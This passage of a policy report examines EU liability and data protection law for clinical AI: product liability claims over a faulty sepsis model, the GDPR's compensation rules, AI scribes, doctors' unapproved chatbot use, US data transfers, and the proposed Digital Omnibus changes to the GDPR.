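The family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. They start with little more than the patient's chart, while the company has the test results, the logs and complaints from other hospitals. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. A chart showing a rising temperature, missing blood results and an unchanged score would probably be enough to make the claim plausible. The documents the company prepared to obtain its CE mark can then be used as evidence against it. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them, and can order the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

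The Directive also shifts part of the burden of proof through rebuttable presumptions:

- **Withheld evidence.** If the company does not disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes a defect.
- **Breach of safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The MDR's requirements already count. The AI Act's requirements for medical devices cannot help before August 2028.
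- **Obvious malfunction.** An alarm that crashed in the middle of the night would qualify, but a plausible wrong score probably would not.
- **Typical harm.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that damage is typical of such a defect. Untreated sepsis is typical of a silent sepsis alarm.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the family needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

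The last presumption could matter most for neural networks, and companies are uneasy about it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on how courts should apply these rules.

Even with a presumption, the company can try to show that prompt treatment would not have saved this patient. The family will probably have to pay for both a medical expert and an IT expert. The expense may deter them from suing if the damages are modest, as they can be when an elderly patient without dependants dies.

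### Defences, shared fault and time limits

Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so the company cannot plead its own ignorance. For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the software. The defence would probably fail here, because deleting blood results from old records would have revealed the problem. It might succeed for a truly new kind of failure.

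A CE mark is no defence in itself. The company would have to prove that the law required the feature that made the product unsafe.

If a nurse was careless too, the company still owes the family the full amount. It can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. This rule makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass the cost to the clinician nearest the patient, but it doesn't protect the clinician from disciplinary proceedings or a damaged career.

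The family has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects at €70 million or more. The new directive removed that option, which matters when a model makes the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals.

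### Which countries are ready?

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

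Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed a law that applies from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Dutch bill was still before the lower house on 3 September, when the house received the government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

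The delay affects patients because a person cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company until national law implements it. Until then, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A patient who loses out may be able to sue the state for the delay, but that means a second lawsuit.

Countries may make the rules stricter or looser only where the Directive permits it, but Reed Smith describes several differences between them. Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-the-art defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted the "excessive difficulties" test in less demanding language, which may conflict with the Directive.

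### Compensation under Article 82 GDPR

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from a breach of the regulation has a right to compensation. The Directive leaves this right intact, so the family could claim under both.

Suppose the blood results were missing because the hospital's system had filed them under another patient's name. The hospital would then have held inaccurate data about both patients, and the family could argue that this breach caused the death. The family would not need to prove carelessness, because the hospital must show that it was "not in any way responsible".

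The claim usually fails if the data were correct but the model was wrong, because a bad prediction is not obviously a breach of the GDPR. The accuracy principle forbids incorrect data, but an estimated risk of 4% is not false merely because the patient fell ill. A missing DPIA is a breach, but the family would have to show that the patient would have lived if the hospital had written one. The company is liable under Article 82 only if it processed her data. If it was only a processor, it must also have broken its own duties or the hospital's instructions. Since the GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, the family would rely on the harm she suffered while alive, and national law decides whether they inherit that claim.

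The CJEU has interpreted Article 82 in a series of cases since 2023:

- In *Österreichische Post* (2023), it required a breach, actual damage and a causal link. A breach alone is not enough, but the damage need not be serious.
- *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) followed a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency. Fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can count as damage, and the controller must prove that its security was adequate.
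- *Medizinischer Dienst der Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023) concerned an employee's health data. The court held that compensation must make good the damage but not punish, so the seriousness of the controller's fault does not increase it.
- In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a purely hypothetical risk of misuse did not count as damage.
- In *juris* (2024), a controller could not escape liability just by blaming an employee who had ignored instructions.

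These rulings make small privacy claims easier to bring, but damages can still be low. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in November 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. A death would justify far more, but the family would face the same dispute about causation as in a negligence claim. Article 82 is most useful when a hospital leaks records or mixes up patients.

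### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault rather than strict liability, such as the negligence claim against the hospital. It would have let courts order companies and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. Once a claimant had proved fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. The family might have used this rule to link the hospital's poor monitoring to the low score.

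The proposal would have helped patients less than its supporters often suggest. Its recitals excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice, as most clinical AI does today. The proposal might have covered harm from an alarm that failed to sound when nobody had assessed the patient, but probably not harm from a doctor accepting the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Parliament debated the issue again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a law that also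 covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, another Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

Kokalari's argument is weak when applied to injured patients, because the AI Act sets duties and fines but gives patients no right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive lets them claim compensation from companies in many cases, but it does not cover hospitals that only use the software, or harm such as discrimination that causes no injury.

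### Few countries have liability standards for health AI

Only 8% of the 50 countries that responded to a WHO/Europe survey published in November 2025 had liability standards for AI in health. Legal uncertainty was the most common barrier to adoption, cited by 43 countries, followed by cost, cited by 39 (UN News, 2025). Nearly all countries thought clear liability rules would help adoption, according to Global Issues' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare* (2025).

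Patients outside the 8% of countries with special liability rules for AI can still have a claim, because ordinary negligence and product liability law apply there. The survey also predates every national law that implements the new Directive. But it shows that governments find the legal position unclear, and Kluge has since called for liability standards in every country that uses AI in health care.

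### What each side wants

David Novillo Ortiz of WHO/Europe warned that, without clear legal standards, clinicians may hesitate to rely on AI. Doctors' groups have asked for liability to fall on those who have control. The American Medical Association, for example, has argued since 2019 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and reduce them, which will often be the developer.

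Manufacturers worry about the number of lawsuits as well as the rules. The German device makers' association BVMed (2026) lists as additional risks easier collective actions and the spread of litigation funding, in which investors pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. For patients, both are benefits, since few families could afford such a case alone.

The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the AI Liability Directive in 2022 because consumers would still have had to prove fault. In 2020, the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for those who operate high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation of up to €2 million for a death or injury. Insurers opposed a general duty to insure AI, partly because they had too little claims data to price the risk. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

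### No-fault compensation

Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett (2021) argued that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care, because patients will find it even harder to prove who was negligent. Under such a scheme, a fund or insurer pays patients without anyone having to establish blame.

Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway have run schemes of this kind for decades. In Sweden, an injured patient applies to the care provider's insurer and does not have to prove negligence. The scheme also covers injuries from faulty medical equipment. But it covers a missed diagnosis only if someone overlooked observable symptoms or interpreted them in a way that departed from accepted practice. It would therefore cover the woman in the example if staff overlooked a fever recorded in her chart, but perhaps not if only the model could have warned them.

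France has a public fund for serious medical accidents in which nobody was at fault. It is a poor fit for missed diagnoses because it requires that the care itself caused the injury, and this patient died of her own illness. A fund for clinical AI would need its own rule, such as paying when a correctly working system would have raised an alert.

The usual objection to no-fault schemes is that they weaken the incentive to be careful. A fund could reduce this problem by recovering its costs from manufacturers of defective products and charging higher contributions for software with many claims. Its claims records would also show patterns that one family cannot see, such as the same failure in ten hospitals. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to use compensation schemes only where victims would otherwise get nothing because no one can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent,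 and preferably without public money. A broader scheme for medical injuries would have to rest on national health law, as the Nordic ones do.

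## What changes when doctors and patients use general-purpose language models?

A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can draft a discharge letter, explain a blood result or suggest a diagnosis, although its developer didn't build it specifically for any of these tasks. The company selling the sepsis model can test it for its one stated purpose before sale, but nobody can test a general-purpose model for every question people might type. An outside company usually runs the model on its own servers, so patient data leave the hospital. The model can also produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones.

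### Software that listens to consultations

An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note or letter from it. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, took part in the review of the English health service's guidance, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. In a typical system, the data take this path:

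1. A phone or computer in the consulting room records the conversation and sends the sound to the company's servers.
2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript.
3. A language model condenses the transcript into a draft.
4. The clinician corrects and signs the draft, which then enters the patient's record.
5. The hospital or the company deletes the recording and the transcript.

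The English guidance allows this deletion once the clinician has signed, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). If the company stores any data, the hospital must give it clear instructions on how long to keep them.

The hospital is normally the controller and the scribe company its processor. A firm that supplies the language model or the servers is another processor, and the hospital has to approve it. As with the sepsis model, a company that keeps recordings to improve its own product becomes a controller. The recordings also contain more than the note needs. For example, a patient's daughter who comes along may mention her own depression.

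The GDPR does not usually require patients to consent to a scribe, because hospitals can rely on the care exception, but it does require hospitals to inform them. The English guidance suggests notices in waiting areas. National law can be stricter, as in Germany, where criminal law forbids recording a private conversation without permission, so doctors have to ask first. Many of the therapists quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* thought that recording a session required the client's explicit consent.

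AI scribes save doctors a small amount of time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 American outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. With one scribe, Nabla, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds from 4 minutes 30 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in a comparison group (24x7's *Evidence grows AI scribe accuracy concerns remain*). For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, that 23-second difference adds up to less than eight minutes. In a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, a scribe reduced both exhaustion and time spent on notes, according to Consultant360.

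A larger study without random assignment compared more than 1,800 American scribe users with 6,770 colleagues. TechTarget reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, whereas some had claimed savings of an hour a day. They did not spend less time on records outside working hours. Only 32% of users had the scribe on in more than half of their visits, and they cut their documentation time by three times as much (Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*).

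There is less evidence on errors. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* quotes John Mafi, the senior researcher in the 238-physician trial, as saying that scribes "occasionally generate clinically significant inaccuracies". The quote gives no error rate that a hospital could put in its DPIA. The nearest substitute is a comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries, cited in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), although it did not involve recordings. Reviewers who did not know who had written each summary rated the language model's summaries as highly overall as the physicians'. But they found more errors in the model's summaries, mostly omissions, and judged these summaries potentially more harmful.

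Omissions are hard to spot because a fluent note gives no sign that anything is missing. Clinicians need to compare the draft with what they remember of the consultation, not just read it for plausibility. Under the English guidance, they remain fully responsible for the record. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the guidance also recommends extra checks in complex situations such as translation. Reviewing drafts depends on human attention, which often failed in the experiments on automation bias.

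### Doctors who enter patient details in public chatbots

Many clinicians use chatbots that their employer has not approved, a practice known as "shadow AI". Its scale is uncertain, but three surveys show how common generative AI has become: a British survey reported in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), a Europe-wide survey by Kral, Hassan and colleagues in *AI meets gastroenterology practice* (2026), and a survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues at a Romanian hospital.

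| Who answered | Share using generative AI | Training or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,005 British general practitioners, 2025 | 25% in clinical work, up from 20% in 2024 | 95% reported no professional training |
| 966 gastroenterologists in 34 European countries, 2025 | 55% | 8% had formal training |
| 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 2026 | 44% for documentation, at least weekly | About one in five knew of any guidance from the hospital |

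People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The Romanian survey had no question about whether staff entered identifiable data, so its figures measure chatbot use, not GDPR breaches.

In the Romanian survey, 89% of the 56 regular users used ChatGPT, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked 70% of the drafts line by line, and 64% of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the software more tended to check less. Only 30% of regular users were concerned about confidentiality, compared with 66% of the other staff.

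Interviews give more direct evidence of breaches. The researcher Júlia Keserű spoke to more than 50 hospital employees, academics and patient advocates in Europe for an investigation published on 24 November 2026. According to *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, overworked doctors were entering identifiable patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini, though interviews cannot establish how many doctors do this. Keserű partly blamed the number and complexity of EU rules, which made it hard for hospitals to comply and for European start-ups to supply approved tools.

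A doctor who pastes an identifiable letter into a personal chatbot account can breach several GDPR duties. The hospital has no processor contract with the company, so it has disclosed health data to a third party. The GDPR's healthcare exception is unlikely to cover this, since it requires someone bound by professional secrecy to be responsible for the data. The patient doesn't know about the disclosure, and the hospital can't control how long the company keeps the text. Deleting the name may not prevent identification if the letter mentions a rare disease, an age and a small town. The hospital is usually responsible for the breach as controller. Under the CJEU's *juris* judgment, it can't avoid liability just by blaming a disobedient employee. The doctor may also have broken medical confidentiality.

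The Dutch data protection authority has received several reports of data breaches caused by chatbot use. In one case, an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data in a chatbot against the practice's rules (Computable). The authority warned that most chatbot companies store everything users enter (Security Management, *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI chatbot*). The Dutch disability care association VGN (2025) advises against ever entering personal or medical data in chatbots, and suggests using them for tasks such as rewriting a leaflet in plain language.

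A ban on general-purpose language models is hard to enforce on private phones. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues analysed a survey of 357 Swedish physicians from the winter of 2023–24 in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*. Some physicians used unapproved tools for a second opinion on a rare case, or for paperwork their hospital's systems handled badly. The researchers concluded that prohibition alone would not meet these needs.

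Hospitals can instead offer an approved tool under contract. One candidate is MedGPT, an assistant from the French company Synapse Medicine that more than 300,000 French health professionals have used. It opened to ten more European countries in November 2026 and adapts its answers to each country's medical guidelines (Frapin, 2026, *L'IA médicale française MedGPT déployée dans dix pays européens*). A contract can settle who the data controller is and how the company may use the data, but staff still have to check the answers.

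### Patients who ask a chatbot

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In a representative German survey of 1,145 people, 45% said they used chatbots for health information (Logan, *30 percent of Germans trust AI chatbot diagnoses as much as doctors’*).

The leading companies' dedicated health services are not available to people in Germany. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States, who can connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app. Notebookcheck reported that the service remained blocked in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Microsoft limits its version to American subscribers, according to its *About Copilot Health*. IAPP's *The health AI agent rush* compares five such products, all available only in the United States.

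Europeans can still type their symptoms into an ordinary chatbot or upload a discharge letter, often on less protective terms. OpenAI does not train on connected records, or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings. Other health conversations follow the user's general training setting. A patient in Lyon who uploads her scan report therefore has to switch training off herself, while an American who connects her records doesn't. Microsoft likewise promises not to train on data in its health service, though it stores conversations there for 18 months by default.

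The GDPR does not apply to a patient who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to the company that provides the chatbot. To process the patient's health data, the company needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, most plausibly explicit consent. The company is not bound by a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

OpenAI tests its models' health advice on scenarios written with physicians, and reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on one such test. But an independent analysis of the earlier, limited version of ChatGPT Health found that it did not always respond reliably to emergencies and suicidal thoughts (Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026)).

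People using a language model for medical advice can get much worse results than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important details, and others did not pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

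The participants were not ill, and the models were from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a company can confirm this only by testing them with real people.

### When does a chatbot become a medical device?

The manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether a product is a medical device under the MDR, so the same language model can be part of a medical device in one product and not in another. The CJEU ruled in *Brain Products* (2012) that a system for recording brain activity is not a medical device if its manufacturer does not intend a medical use. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect problems such as drug interactions or excessive doses.

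OpenAI and Microsoft both state that their health services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This is probably enough to keep a general chatbot that also answers medical questions from counting as a medical device. A service that reads a person's records and explains her new blood result is closer to the software in *Snitem*, and a European authority might not accept the disclaimer if the advertising suggested otherwise.

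Petersson and colleagues argue that doctors who use ChatGPT for clinical reasoning lack a legal basis because it has no CE mark, but this may go too far, since the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers. The doctor is more likely to face legal trouble under national rules on professional care, because a court could ask why she relied on a tool whose maker warned against this use. But a hospital that sets up a general model to triage emergency patients gives the software a medical purpose, and may then have to meet a manufacturer's duties.

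Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on what it does. The UK regulator considers scribes medical devices if they produce summaries for a medical purpose, according to Burges Salmon's *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance*. A program that only transcribes speech would not normally qualify. In the EU, a scribe that also suggests diagnoses would be hard to market as office software.

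### Invented facts and the accuracy principle

The sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is either true or false, unlike a risk estimate. If an AI scribe wrongly adds it to a note and the clinician signs the note, the hospital holds inaccurate personal data and must correct them. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, the patient can also have missing facts added.

Deleting the recording of a consultation makes disputes about the note harder to settle. If the note omits the chest pain that a patient says she mentioned, the only remaining evidence is her word and the doctor's memory. But keeping every recording for years would create a large store of intimate conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to show patients the note promptly and delete the recording a week or two later.

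A task force of the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2024 that warning users that a chatbot's answers may be wrong helps with transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. In 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his own children, alongside true details such as his home town. A company can block a false answer, but it usually cannot find and correct one fact in a model's parameters. No EU court appears to have decided what accuracy requires in such cases.

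ChatGPT can create memories from patients' health conversations, so an invented diagnosis might influence later answers until the patient notices and deletes the memory.

### When may patient data go to American companies?

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EEA. A transfer can rely on an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard, or on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has drafted and the recipient signs (Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*). A doctor's private upload to a service in the United States also needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, so meeting the transfer rules does not by itself make the upload lawful.

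The European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States in 2023, based on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It covers only American companies that have certified they follow the framework's rules. A hospital should therefore check that its supplier is on the official list and ask which other firms will receive the data. Storing data on servers in Europe does not remove the issue entirely, because American law can require a US company to hand over data it controls abroad.

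The CJEU struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of American surveillance (WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025)). The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged the current arrangement, the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, arguing among other things that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without enough control. The EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, so the framework remained a valid basis for transfers (Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers where the DPF stands post Latombe* (2025)).

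Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025, asking it to annul the adequacy decision itself (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The CJEU does not appear to have ruled yet, so hospitals can still use the framework. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. The General Court had judged the decision by the situation in 2023, so it did not consider later changes to American oversight bodies.

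If the EU-US Data Privacy Framework no longer applied, hospitals would have to switch to standard contractual clauses and assess whether American law undermined them. After the Privacy Shield judgment, many organisations added encryption so that the recipient could not read the data. This does not work for an ordinary language model, which has to process readable text to summarise a consultation. A hospital that depends on an American AI scribe should therefore have a European supplier or a model on its own computers in reserve.

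## Do the data protection rules hold back medical AI, and should they be loosened?

Researchers and companies complain that the GDPR slows health research in Europe, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of it. The complaint is partly justified, but many of the documented delays come from national rules that the proposal would leave in place.

### One study, sixteen procedures

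In 2016, a research team asked for ethical approval in 16 European countries for the same study of intensive care patients aged 80 and over. The study only observed patients and used coded data. De Lange, Guidet and colleagues (2019) reported that the first decision took 7 days in the fastest country and 300 in the slowest. Seven of the countries required consent from patients or their relatives. Only six of the 16 national coordinators were satisfied with the process.

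These differences existed before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. The regulation has not removed them, because it lets each country write its own research exception and add conditions for health data.

Damage to research is easier to trace to the GDPR when European data go to the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, has said that US law prevents it from signing the EU's standard contractual clauses. *Science* magazine reported in 2019 that Finland's public health institute had stopped sending data to an NIH study of diabetes genes that had run for about 25 years. In 2021, three federations of European academies said that more than 5,000 NIH projects with European partners were affected in 2019 alone. "Affected" can mean anything from extra paperwork to a complete halt, so the figure does not show how much research was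 lost.

No published study appears to have measured how many clinical AI systems the GDPR has delayed or prevented. The closest evidence comes from phone apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared when the GDPR began to apply, and that launches of new apps fell by half. The timing makes the GDPR a likely cause, but apps funded by advertising are a poor guide to hospital software.

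Other obstacles would remain under any data protection law. Developers will still face delays if a hospital stores blood results in incompatible formats or has nobody to extract them. In the WHO/Europe survey, cost was almost as common a barrier to AI as legal uncertainty, which covers liability and medical device law as well as data protection. Large studies are possible under the GDPR, which applied to both the Swedish and the German breast screening studies.

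### Who is missing when patients must consent

Requiring consent can badly distort medical data, as it did in a Canadian stroke registry. Nurses at 20 hospitals asked stroke patients or their families for permission to include their records, and obtained it for 39% of patients in the first phase and 51% in the second (Tu et al., 2004). Of the patients in the registry, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those left out. Many of the sickest had died or could not answer by the time a nurse reached them. If half of all patients had been included, the overall death rate would have been 14.3%, about twice the rate in the registry.

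A sepsis model trained only on patients who consented would have the same problem. Its training data would include few of the patients who deteriorate fastest, and those are the most important ones to recognise.

The stroke registry is an extreme case. Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies of medical records and found that about 67% of the 161,604 eligible patients consented. Those who consented differed from those who didn't in age, sex, income or health. The differences didn't run in a consistent direction, so researchers cannot correct for the bias with a standard formula.

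An opt-out loses far fewer people than a consent requirement. In a 2023 review by de Man and colleagues, average participation was 84% when patients had to agree and 97% when they had to object. In the one study that tried both methods, the gap was much wider, 21% against 96%. This is strong evidence against requiring consent for every reuse of records, but it only partly counts against the GDPR, which has an exception that allows research without consent. The consent requirement usually comes from national law, from the lack of a national law that would support the exception, or from a strict regulator such as Italy's.

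### What patients accept, and how England lost their trust

Most people accept some commercial use of health records, on conditions. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for the Wellcome Trust, 61% of British respondents said they would rather give companies access to the records than lose the research, while 17% rejected commercial access under any circumstances. Support depended on a clear public benefit. People objected most to use by insurers and marketing companies, and the EHDS bans both uses.

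England's health service ignored these conditions in its care.data programme. It planned to collect records from every general practice and link them to hospital data for planning and research. A 2012 law allowed this without consent, though patients could opt out. The service sent a leaflet to households in January 2014, but only 29% of people in a BBC poll remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that a society of actuaries had obtained hospital data on 47 million patients for work on insurance. The health service suspended the programme that February, and the government closed it in July 2016.

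Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argued that care.data had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", because it went beyond what people expected doctors to do with their records. Researchers lost access to the data for years, so weak safeguards also harm science.

The GDPR would not necessarily have saved the programme. England tried again with a similar plan and little publicity in 2021, when the UK's version of the regulation was in force. More than a million people opted out of sharing their records in about a month, and the government postponed the collection indefinitely. A law can require notices and safeguards, but patients may still refuse if they learn about a project from the newspapers.

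### The Digital Omnibus and its path through the Council

The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

National governments in the Council at first removed much of the proposal. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*, their first compromise deleted the new definition of personal data and the Commission's power to set criteria for pseudonymised data. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the changes to scientific research and to Article 22 were gone too.

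Several of these ideas returned in later drafts with different wording. Governments were due to agree in June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The governments adopted a position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany's known objections concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not health data.

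### The definition of personal data

The Commission wanted to write into the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It presented this as a summary of the CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. Under the proposed text, data would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

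For health data, an example in the proposal's introductory text could have mattered more than the definition. The example was the EHDS's ban on re-identifying patients, given as a legal prohibition that can make identification unlikely. A company with an EHDS permit could have used this to argue that its coded records were not personal data and that only the EHDS's rules bound it.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the new definition in their joint opinion of February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). France and Poland welcomed the deletion of the new definition in comments that Table.Media published as *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), though Poland remained open to a solution that left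 the definition alone.

The October position keeps the definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). As in the CJEU's judgment, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone from them. If the third party passed them to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. The EDPB would have to explain which pseudonymisation techniques are good enough.

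The sepsis company would gain little from this, because its close work with the hospitals would still make it hard to show that its data are anonymous. A developer that buys coded records at arm's length would have a stronger case that they are anonymous, as long as they are not detailed enough to identify anyone.

### Legitimate interest for developing AI

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would have let a controller rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless patients' interests outweighed the controller's or another law required consent. It would also have given people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB and EDPS considered the article unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests. If legislators kept it, the two bodies wanted clarity on the balancing test and the right to object, and more transparency, as summarised in *Unpacking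 the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

The Council kept the idea as Article 88bis. Cornelißen reports that the balancing test remains and that the right to object under Article 21 applies. The Council's version is weaker than the Commission's in one respect, because Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons.

The privacy organisation noyb, by contrast, argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans". That probably goes too far, because the June draft, set out in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), explicitly left the other conditions of legitimate interest in place. But noyb has a point that naming AI in the law would make it easier for companies to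 pass the balancing test, and that the added safeguards mostly repeat existing duties.

The article would change almost nothing for the sepsis project, because the company can already rely on legitimate interests and all the partners would still need an Article 9 exception to use health data.

### Health data left over in a training set

The proposed Article 9(2)(k) sounds like the most useful change for medical AI. It would add an exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI, but it is meant for developers who do not want such data and cannot avoid collecting some. For example, a company might train speech recognition on customer service calls and find that a few callers mention their depression.

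The EDPB and EDPS asked for a clearer scope. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, Latvia objected more fundamentally that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. In April, the Council's presidency suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing.

A narrow form of the exception survived in October. According to Cornelißen, developers may not collect sensitive data deliberately and must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

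The June draft explicitly requires developers who need sensitive data for their purpose to use one of the existing Article 9 exceptions. The sepsis model cannot be trained without diagnoses and blood results, so the new exception would not cover it. It would also exclude nearly every other model built to diagnose or predict illness.

General-purpose chatbots would benefit more, because their training data contain health details that people have posted online. But the June draft excluded data that people give a system while using it. If a patient uploaded her scan report, the company would still need her explicit consent or another exception.

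### Scientific research

The Commission proposed the GDPR's first binding definition of scientific research. It would include technological development and work with a commercial aim, as long as the research contributed to knowledge, served society and met ethical standards. The EDPB and EDPS supported a common definition.

The Council dropped the definition of research in the spring, then brought it back with stricter conditions. The June draft required researchers to work independently, follow a systematic method and produce verifiable, transparent results. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe welcomes the Council's progress but asks that the definition also cover basic and exploratory research and attempts to reproduce earlier results. It wants the law to define research by its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation.

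The sepsis partners could more easily tell whether their project qualifies, and it would be harder for a regulator in one country to reject what another accepts. The partners would still need an EU or national law to support the research exception in Article 9.

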